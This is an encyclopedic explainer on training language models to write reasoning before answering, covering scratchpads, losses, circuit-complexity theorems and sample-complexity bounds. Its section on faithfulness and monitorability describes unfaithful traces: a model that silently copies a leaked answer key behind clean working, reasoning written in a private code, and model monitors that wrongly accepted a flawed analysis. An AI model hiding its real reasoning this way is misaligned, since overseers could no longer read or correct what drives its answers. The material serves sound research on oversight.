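# Chain-of-thought supervision: training language models to write out their reasoning before they answer

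## What it means to write reasoning before an answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question immediately or write out some working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought (CoT), and they call the chain written for a particular problem a trace. In chain-of-thought supervision, the model learns to produce the intermediate steps as well as the answer. In answer-only supervision, which theory papers call end-to-end supervision, the model learns from only questions and final answers.

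Developers now train most leading models to write out reasoning before they answer. This has helped models solve more problems, and it also produces a readable text that looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether the text improves the answer is a separate question from whether it is such an account, but people easily confuse the two.

### Tokens and forward passes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Software around the network picks one token from that distribution, either the most likely or a random draw, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop".

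In one run of the network, called a forward pass, the text enters as vectors of numbers, passes through a fixed stack of layers, and comes out as the distribution for the next token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 126 (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). A model uses as many layers for the next word of a nursery rhyme as for the first digit of a long product. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed the poor arithmetic of the large models of the time at least partly to this limit, because the models had to finish a calculation of any length in one pass.

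Written text gets round the limit because it becomes input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. Such a person would jot down partial results. In their notation, if $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps and $M$ is the network, then

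$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". Nothing else survives from one pass to the next. Real systems do keep a cache of earlier internal vectors to save time, but the cache holds only what the network would compute again from the same tokens. Those vectors are also of limited use for a long calculation. A layer can look back only at what the layers beneath it computed at earlier positions, so a result that the network reaches near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a written token.

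### Adding 29 and 57

Nye and colleagues called the space for written steps a scratchpad. In their example, the input is the sum 29 + 57, with spaces between the digits so that each digit is its own token. In answer-only training, the target, or the text the model should learn to produce, is the two tokens 8 6. In scratchpad training, the target is the long addition taught at school, followed by 8 6.

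| Text in the target | What it records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | The whole sum, with the carry (C) at zero |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16: write 6, carry 1, tens column still to do |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8: write 8, nothing to carry |
| `0 8 6` | The last carry in front of the digits |
| `8 6` | The answer, after a marker that closes the scratchpad |

The short target is harder than it looks because people add from right to left, but the model writes from left to right. Its first token must be the 8, which depends on a carry from the other column, so one forward pass must add 9 and 7, register the carry, and add it to 2 and 5. A modern network can do this for two digits without much difficulty. With eight digits, a carry can pass through every column, and the leading digit then depends on all of them. In the long target, each token takes at most about one column's worth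 of work, because the line above already contains the carry. Nye and colleagues found that sufficiently large models learned addition this way when answer-only training had failed.

### The loss, with and without the working

Both targets go through the same training procedure. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. For the answer alone it is

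$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(8 \mid x) - \log p(6 \mid x, 8)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 50% to the 8 and then 90% to the 6, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.80. If it assigned 100% to both, the loss would be zero.

With reasoning in the target, the model has to give a high probability to reasoning and answer together, and the chain rule of probability splits that into two factors:

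$$p(z, y \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

$$L_{\text{CoT}} = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the standard objective as two terms, over triples of question, expert trace and answer. The first term trains the model to write the trace given the question. The second trains it to answer given the question and the trace. Neither term directly trains the model to answer correctly without writing a trace first, so any improvement in that ability is a by-product.

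During this kind of training, the model receives the supplied trace and predicts each token from the correct text before it. A single run of the network scores all positions in parallel. At test time, the model gets only the question and has to write the trace itself, one token at a time. If it makes an error, such as a wrong carry in arithmetic, that error becomes part of the input for every later token.

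The working for 29 + 57 takes about two dozen tokens and the answer takes two, so most terms in the plain sum of log-probabilities come from the working. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, warns that a wrong answer can have little effect on the total when the trace is long. It gives the reasoning and the answer separate weights that change during training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) applies its likelihood loss only to what it calls action tokens: the end of the reasoning, calls to outside tools, and the end of the model's turn. On the reasoning tokens, the model isn't trained to imitate any text and is only penalized for drifting away from the original model. Developers can therefore train a model on text that contains reasoning without training it to imitate that reasoning.

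### What "forcing" a model to think first amounts to

Developers who train a model this way set the order of its text, though people often describe this as forcing the model to think before it answers. The model writes its working first, usually between an opening and a closing marker, and then its answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, add a small loss on just those two markers, and they insert the closing marker themselves if the model is still writing at the maximum length.

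The order matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models example solutions with the working after the answer, and the models did about as well as with no working at all. One would expect this, since a model can't use working it hasn't written yet as input to its answer. They also had models write a row of dots in place of the working, which gives them extra forward passes but no content. That did not help either, so the content of the working mattered for those models.

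Writing out reasoning gives the model more passes and a place to put intermediate results. Nye and colleagues suggest that it can also keep small errors from growing over a long calculation. The model's internal vectors can be slightly off, but writing the state down as tokens rounds it at each step to an exact value, such as a 6 or a 7.

Training does not force the model to use the reasoning it wrote. When the model produces the 8, its input contains both the line `0 8 6` and the original sum, `2 9 + 5 7`. It can copy the line, add the numbers again, or do some of both, and the loss is the same if the right digits get the same probability. In the notation above, training raises $p(y \mid x, z)$, and a model that ignores $z$ and works from $x$ can achieve this as well as one that uses $z$. Training should favour using the written working on sums too long for a single pass, because ignoring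 it would reduce accuracy, but this pressure is weak on easy sums.

### Prompting, imitation and reward

Three different practices go by the name of chain of thought, and findings about one often turn up in arguments about another.

Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the ability to write out the steps must come from what the model has already learned. Wei and colleagues put worked examples before the question, eight in most of their tests, and the model answered in the same manner. Later work found that an instruction to think step by step could be enough on its own.

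Training on supplied steps uses the loss described above. People can write the steps, or a program can print them, as with long addition. Another model, usually a stronger one, can also generate them, which researchers call distillation. In each case the trained model learns to produce text like its source's, including the mistakes.

When developers reward answers, the model writes its own trace and then an answer, and a checker compares only the answer with the known solution $y^\star$. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

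$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, z)} \left[ \mathbf{1}\{y = y^\star\} \right]$$

This is the chance of a right answer, averaged over the traces that the model tends to write. A reward for a right answer is an outcome reward, and developers maximise it by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever preceded a reward more likely. A rambling trace for 29 + 57 that ends on 86 gets the same reward as the textbook one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with rewards for correct answers and for the output format, but none for the content of the reasoning. Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a trace, is meant to address this, but the prominent published recipes they discuss don't use it.

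The idea predates the term "chain of thought." Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written rationales and trained a model to write the rationale before picking a multiple-choice option. Scratchpads followed in 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. STaR, also from 2022, is a method in which a model writes traces, keeps those that reach the right answer, and trains on them. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. At that time, "reasoning models" were a special class. Wang and colleagues now describe the prevailing approach to training them as imitation of worked traces followed by rewards for checkable answers, and Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought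 Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, treat writing a long chain of thought before the answer as normal for modern language models.

### Valid, faithful, legible, monitorable

Ling and colleagues called their model's rationale "a more faithful representation" of the steps than an explanation written afterwards, because the rationale came before the answer and led to it. Much of the research since then disputes or qualifies that inference. To follow the dispute, readers need four terms that are near-synonyms in everyday speech.

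A trace is valid if it is a correct derivation of the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) require each step to be correct under the rules of its field and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. A program can check this when problems have a known structure. Puduppully and colleagues use such a checker for synthetic school mathematics. It tests whether the trace defines every quantity before using it, draws on the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right, and ends with the quantity to be found. It rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity happens to have the right value. Validity depends only on the text and the problem, not on the network's internal computation.

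A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, split this into two requirements. The network's internal activity must encode the content of the reasoning step, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. Researchers can test a whole response or a single step for faithfulness, but most tests so far have assessed whole responses or whole models, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

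A trace can also be useful without explaining anything. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term follows from the earlier ones by a formula. The terms 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are all used to compute the next one, 42, but listing them doesn't explain the computation.

The clearest failure of faithfulness is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the trace justifies an answer the model had already reached by other means. This is possible only if the model can reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, an ability called its no-CoT capability. Bürger and colleagues set a strict cut-off, counting a trace as necessary only if the model gives that answer less than 1% of the time when it has to answer directly. Even a necessary trace can omit something that influenced the answer.

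Legibility, the most modest of the four, is whether a human can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. The paper also scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same output.

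Monitorability is how well a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can identify a given property of a model's behaviour by reading its trace. The property may be what influenced the answer, which steps the model took, or whether it cheated, and the same trace can be useful for identifying one of these and useless for another. Part of the term's appeal is that monitorability can be measured. Emmons and colleagues note that one can count how often a monitor is right, but nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a network's internal computation as reasoning. Developers have begun to publish measurements of monitorability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results on a public set of tests, using a score that rewards a monitor for catching the property without raising false alarms.

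The sum of 29 and 57 is enough to distinguish the four. Suppose the prompt sometimes contains, by accident, an answer key with 86 in it.

| What the model writes and does | Valid? | Legible? | Faithful? | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the textbook carries, uses them, answers 86 | Yes | Yes | Yes | That the sum is right and, if the reader trusts the trace, how the model got it |
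| Writes the textbook carries, copies the key, answers 86 | Yes | Yes | No | That the sum is right, but not that the key played a part |
| Writes "9 + 7 = 15", uses it, answers 85 | No | Yes | Yes | Where the mistake happened |
| Writes the carries in a private code with every digit one too high, uses them, answers 86 | Once decoded | No | Yes | Very little, until someone breaks the code |

The first two traces are word-for-word identical, so reading alone cannot tell them apart. Tests of faithfulness therefore change something in the prompt or the trace, or look inside the network. The private code adapts a case from Levy and colleagues, in which a program adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back.

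Li and colleagues' main argument is that good evidence for one property does not establish another. In one of their cases, a model looking for security flaws in computer code wrote that null characters inside a text would make a program underestimate the text's length and overflow its memory. The explanation was readable, and a jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the overflow the model described cannot happen. Across all 59 test cases for that model, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

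## Theory: what written steps let a transformer compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every position in the text, each layer of a transformer gathers information from earlier positions, which is called attention, and passes the result through a small network. Theorists have worked out which problems a transformer can solve if it must answer at once, and which it can solve if it writes out steps first. The difference comes from how many operations the transformer can carry out one after another.

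### Serial depth

Within a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, the model can therefore do at most as many steps as it has layers, times a small constant for the work inside each layer. Wider vectors or a longer prompt increase only the amount of work the model can do in parallel.

Each token a transformer writes becomes input to its first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that the "effective depth" grows in proportion to the number of tokens written. For example, a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a calculation through about 96,000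 layers.

This works only if the token contains a result. Li, Liu and colleagues give that as the reason the rows of dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment didn't help.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with Boolean circuits, loop-free networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates measures the total work. The depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, measures how long the work takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. In the first three classes below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

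| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, gates with any number of inputs | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Counting the 1s in a string |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, two inputs per gate | Composing a long list of permutations of five objects |
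| P | Anything an ordinary program can do in a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class includes the ones above it. Addition is in AC0 because a circuit can simultaneously check every place where a carry might start. In the 1980s, theorists proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. TC0 circuits can, so TC0 is strictly larger. Most theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

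### How much each number of steps buys

What a transformer can compute in one pass depends on the precision of its internal numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that if each number has a fixed number of bits, such as 16, however long the text is, a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems in AC0. It therefore can't compute parity on long enough inputs. Most other papers assume logarithmic precision, in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A million tokens would need about 20 bits, enough to store a position in the text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) restates its authors' earlier result that the limit is then TC0.

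That earlier proof assumes the network adds numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that the TC0 limit still holds when fixed-point numbers are rounded after every addition, but left the floating-point case open.

The table shows what happens when the model may write, for an input of length n.

| Steps written | Constant precision (Li, Liu and colleagues) | Logarithmic precision (Merrill and Sabharwal) |
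|---|---|---|
| None | AC0 | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Still AC0 | At most L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | At least all regular languages | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones |
| Any polynomial in n | P/poly | Exactly P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once. Context-sensitive languages are a far larger class, which a machine can recognise with memory proportional to the length of the input. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. It appears in the table because Li, Liu and colleagues allow different weights for each length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths.

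A very short chain adds little. In the proof for constant precision, a circuit tries every possible trace in parallel and keeps the one in which each token is what the model would have written. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 traces. With about log n steps, the number of possible traces is still polynomial, so the circuit stays within AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

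For longer chains, both papers build a transformer by hand. Li, Liu and colleagues' transformer writes one token for each gate of a circuit. Each position's encoding stores the type of the next gate and where its two inputs come from. Attention fetches those two values, and the small network inside the layer computes the gate's output, which becomes the next token. A chain of $T$ tokens can therefore reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates, however deep it is.

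Merrill and Sabharwal instead simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one written token per machine step. Attention serves as the memory, because it can look up what the machine last wrote in a given place. If $t(n)$ is the number of written steps, their main result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

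$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left side of the first line is everything a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps, and the right side is everything it can do with about $t(n)$ cells of memory. The tilde in the second line means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The upper limits hold for standard transformers, but the construction needs an idealised one in which each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the positions it selects, no position attends to itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

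Feng and colleagues proved similar results for two kinds of school mathematics, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. The first task is evaluating an expression with brackets. Each step of the trace shows the result of one operation and copies the rest, so modulo 7 the expression (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 becomes 5 × 4 − 1, then 6 − 1, then 5. A transformer with five layers and a constant width can write such traces for expressions of any length. The second task is solving systems of linear equations, and four layers are enough to write out a solution that eliminates one variable at a time. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can solve either task at every length without a trace, because too little of the work can be done in parallel.

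The transformer's ability to look back at the text also matters. Feng and colleagues showed that a recurrent network of constant size, which keeps only a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, cannot do either task with the same written steps.

### Rearranging five objects

One task is to find the final order of a row of five objects, A B C D E, after following a list of instructions for rearranging it. The instruction 2 3 4 5 1 means that the first place gets the object now in second place, the second gets the one now in third, and so on, and the last gets the one now in first.

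A model that writes the row after each instruction produces the right-hand column:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | A C D B E |
| 3 2 1 4 5 | D C A B E |

Each new letter takes two look-ups. To write the first letter of the last row, the model looks up the first number of the instruction, 3, and then the third letter of the row above, D. The work per letter is the same for the thousandth instruction as for the first, so a few layers are enough for a list of any length.

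In one pass, the model has to produce D C A B E straight after reading the list. If it follows the instructions in order, each row is available only at a higher layer than the row before, so a long list needs more layers than the model has. Merging neighbouring instructions takes fewer layers. The first two combine into 1 3 4 5 2, and at the same time the last two combine into 3 2 1 5 4. These combine into 4 3 1 2 5, which turns A B C D E into D C A B E. Merging takes two rounds for four instructions, ten for about 1,000 and twenty for about a million. Because the number of layers is fixed, this method also runs out of layers if the list is long enough.

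A network can add a long list of numbers modulo 7 by counting how often each number occurs, because their order doesn't matter. Order does matter when the list contains rearrangements to apply one after another, but there is still a constant-depth shortcut for rearrangements of four objects. For five objects, Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth method for it would give one for every problem in NC1. A transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision could therefore handle lists of every length in one pass only if TC0 equals NC1.

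Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task, with freshly generated examples at every training step. One version learned from final answers only and another from written running results. A third was trained to predict the running results at each position of the input, but never received them as text to read. This version tested whether written steps also help by giving the model more information to learn from. Only the version that wrote its results solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

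### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

At constant precision, the advantage of written steps is proved unconditionally. A single pass can only solve problems in AC0, while a linear number of written steps is enough to compute parity, which is outside AC0. At logarithmic precision, the results on permutations, bracketed expressions and linear equations all assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, so they would no longer hold if the two were proved equal. Written steps would still help on the hardest problems in P, unless P also equaled TC0.

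AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 equals NC1. In August, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) described the larger classes that a chain of thought reaches as only "believed" to be more powerful than TC0. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results as of October 7, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none has a title about this question.

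In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the classes VP and VNP differ, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Known limits on majority-type circuits are still modest. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on a decade-old record for circuits only two layers deep. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require ruling out circuits of every constant depth with any polynomial number of gates.

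Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain with a linear number of steps cannot recognise all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as brackets, unless a machine can parse them in roughly quadratic time. The best parsing methods take about as long as matrix multiplication. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25, and in November it proved that arithmetic circuits can't do better. The proof doesn't cover Boolean circuits, as the blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out, so quadratic-time parsing remains possible.

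### Serial steps without text

A network can also gain serial steps by running the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers call this a looped or recurrent-depth transformer. Looping eight times through 12 layers gives a depth of 96 with the weights of only 12 layers. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) traces the idea from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to Ouro, a family of looped language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. *Looped World Models* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Giannou and colleagues that a looped transformer with a constant number of parameters can simulate arbitrary programs.

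Saunshi and colleagues compared looped transformers with chain of thought in 2025. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) reports that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. On some problems it needs far fewer. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that looped transformers can compose a list of permutations in a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. They can do this by merging neighbours, as in the example above. Each loop can merge all the pairs at once, so 1,000 instructions take about ten loops, compared with 1,000 written rows.

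Looping has this advantage because each loop updates the vectors at every position, while a written step adds only one token. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed, in 2025, that logarithmically growing depth helps with recognizing regular languages and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. No known method that works at every length can do the same for a list of 1,000 items with ten written tokens.

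Writing out steps has a memory advantage over looping. Every token stays in the text for later passes to read, so the memory grows with the chain, while a loop keeps revising the same set of vectors. When Saunshi and colleagues simulated a chain of thought with loops, they added scratch positions to the input. Without such extra space, a looped model can run for longer, but it has no room to store a growing list of intermediate results.

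Looping removes a constraint that helps people learn how a model works by reading its traces. When a problem needs more serial steps than a fixed-stack model has layers, the model has to pass some of its intermediate results through text. A looped model can take those steps in its internal vectors and write only the answer.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems address whether suitable weights exist and don't show that training will find them. Li, Liu and colleagues' construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, which developers don't do when they train a language model.

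Transformers can fail to learn a computation that they are able to perform, as addition shows. Addition belongs to AC0, and Li, Liu and colleagues proved that transformers of constant depth and precision can solve every problem in AC0 without writing intermediate steps, if they are wide enough. So for numbers of any given length, some shallow transformer can add in one pass. Yet when Nye and colleagues trained a model on answers alone, it did not learn to add reliably. A trained model's failure to answer directly is therefore weak evidence that the problem needs more serial steps than the model has.

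There is better evidence that training can find weights that use written steps, at least in small models with plenty of clean examples. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their two mathematical tasks and two standard sequence problems. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on worked solutions learned to produce whole solutions and also handled inputs longer than those in training.

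The impossibility results also don't specify the problem size at which a network fails. Feng and colleagues proved only that such a size exists for each depth and each polynomial limit on width. Merging neighbours takes about ten rounds for 1,000 rearrangements, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. The theorem doesn't rule out that a model of that depth could compose every list that fits in its prompt without writing any rows.

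Even when a problem requires written steps, the theory doesn't determine what they look like. A private code, like the one in the earlier addition example, would work as well as plain letters for the next pass. The theory also doesn't show that a model uses the rows it writes when the list is short enough to handle in one pass.

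## Theory: how supervised steps reduce the examples needed

A network that can carry out a computation still has to learn it from data. Learning theorists have shown that this can take far fewer examples when the examples include written steps instead of answers alone, and that for some problems the steps also make the search for the right rule fast enough to be practical.

### Sample complexity

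In the standard framework, a learner has a set of candidate rules, called hypotheses, one of which produced the data. It receives randomly drawn examples and returns a hypothesis that fits all of them. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs.

A short calculation gives a number that is always enough. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than ε of inputs fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If there are $|H|$ hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This falls to δ when

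$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The division by ε means that high accuracy requires many examples, because rare mistakes take a long time to show up. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. A simpler rule, "divisible by 4", gives the wrong answer for only 3 years in every 400. A learner who sees random years with yes-or-no answers needs 398 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one that rules out the simpler rule. If each example also lists the divisions tested, 11 examples are enough for the same chance. The true rule requires a test for divisibility by 100 whenever a year is divisible by 4, and the simpler rule never does, so the written steps differ for a quarter of all years.

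### Training on steps, testing on answers

In chain-of-thought supervision, training penalises errors in the steps and in the answer, but the test counts only the answer. This mismatch makes the value of the steps hard to calculate.

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) bound how often a hypothesis gets the answer wrong by bounding how often it gets either the steps or the answer wrong. A hypothesis that gets both right on 99% of inputs must get the answer right on at least 99%. For a finite set of hypotheses, however, this gives the same bound on the number of examples needed with steps as without them, because the learner has to rule out every hypothesis that writes the wrong steps too often, including those that always reach the right answer.

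Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, count only the hypotheses that matter at test time. Let $h_\star$ be the true hypothesis and $h$ a rival. They define

$$I(h_\star, h) = -\ln \Pr_x\left[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same steps and the same answer on } x\,\right]$$

$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf\left\{\, I(h_\star, h) : h \text{ gives a wrong answer on more than } \varepsilon \text{ of inputs} \,\right\}$$

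The second quantity is the CoT information. The rival that sets it is the one that is hardest to tell from the truth among those with too many wrong answers. Such a rival survives one example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$ and $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. The earlier calculation then gives

$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

For infinite sets of hypotheses, a measure of the set's complexity, $d$, replaces $\ln|H|$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, supervising the steps changes the number of examples needed from $d/\varepsilon$ to $d/I(\varepsilon)$.

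The CoT information is always at least ε. When the steps are unrelated to the answer, it is about equal to ε, and the steps don't reduce the number of examples needed. If every trace completely identifies the rule, the CoT information is infinite and one example is enough.

This argument doesn't require the trained model to write any steps at test time. The steps narrow down the hypotheses during training, regardless of how the chosen hypothesis later computes its answers. The reduction in examples is therefore separate from the extra serial depth that written tokens provide, and a model may need both. In Li, Liu and colleagues' permutation experiment, the version that was trained to predict the running results but never received them as input still failed, despite its richer training signal.

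### A worked case

With 1,000 hypotheses, a 5% chance of failure and a target error of 1%, the numerator is ln 1,000 + ln 20, or about 9.90. With answers alone, about 9.90 / 0.01 = 990 examples are enough. If the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out matches the correct steps and answer on half of all inputs, the CoT information is ln 2, or about 0.693. Since 9.90 / 0.693 is about 14.3, 15 examples with supervised steps are enough.

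| Share of inputs on which the hardest rival matches steps and answer | CoT information | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | About 990 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 94 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 15 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 5 |
| None | Infinite | 1 |

Most of the reduction in examples comes early. If a rival hypothesis can be recognized as wrong from its steps on one input in ten, the number of examples needed already falls by a factor of ten.

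Altabaa and colleagues also proved lower bounds, since a learner might need fewer examples than these. With fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ examples, the probability that some hypothesis with too many wrong answers fits all the training data is at least δ. In the worked case this threshold is 4.3. After four examples, the hardest rival still fits with probability 1/16, which is above the permitted 5%. A learner that may return any hypothesis that fits therefore needs between 5 and 15 examples. With answers alone, and a rival that is wrong on just over 1% of inputs, the same reasoning gives a range of about 300 to 990.

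That lower bound doesn't grow with the number of hypotheses. Another lower bound does, and it also allows for errors in the supplied steps, such as mistakes people make when writing them by hand. This bound depends on how easily typical pairs of hypotheses can be told apart, whereas the upper bound depends on the hypothesis hardest to distinguish from the correct one, so the two bounds may not match.

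### Two simulations

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on two kinds of rule simple enough that a program could check every hypothesis. One was the finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The trace lists the states it visits. For random strings of ten symbols, the CoT information predicted that learning the rule perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with traces. In repeated trials with a learner that picked at random among the hypotheses that fitted the data, the reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The predicted advantage grew with longer strings because each trace covered more of the machine's transitions. Traces that showed only the first few states kept most of the benefit.

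In the other simulation, each new bit was 1 if a weighted sum of the previous eight bits was at least zero, with every weight −1, 0 or 1. The rule ran for 16 steps, and the last bit was the answer. The predicted saving was about sixfold, and the measured saving was about fivefold.

The formula was accurate in both cases, but the benefit differed between them by a factor of about 100, so one example with steps does not replace a fixed number of examples without them. These learners worked by eliminating candidates from a few thousand or so rules, which is very different from adjusting the weights of a neural network, so the simulations are stronger evidence for the formula than for any forecast about language models.

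### Does a longer chain need more examples?

Joshi and colleagues studied fixed next-token rules that, like a language model, are applied repeatedly. Each rule runs $T$ times, and the last token is the answer. They measured the complexity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

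When training examples contain only answers, the number needed grows at most in proportion to $d \times T$, and for some sets of rules it has to grow that fast. When they also include the steps, it grows at most in proportion to $d \log T$. A trace of $T$ tokens splits into $T$ examples of predicting one token from known text, so $m$ traces involve only $mT$ different texts. Without the traces, each prompt could have led to any of about $2^T$ intermediate texts. The bounds depend on the logarithms of these counts, which gives a factor of $\log T$ with the steps and $T$ without them.

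Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, describe a set of rules that illustrates the difference between learning from answers and learning from full traces. Each rule has a hidden, endless string of 0s and 1s. If the text so far is the beginning of that string, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the hidden string starts with $T$ zeros. On a prompt of $k$ zeros, where $k$ is between 1 and $T$, the answer after $T$ steps is the bit at position $k + T$. A learner that sees only answers learns one unknown bit from each prompt, so it needs all $T$ prompts to learn the bits from $T + 1$ to $2T$, while a single trace from the longest prompt contains all of them.

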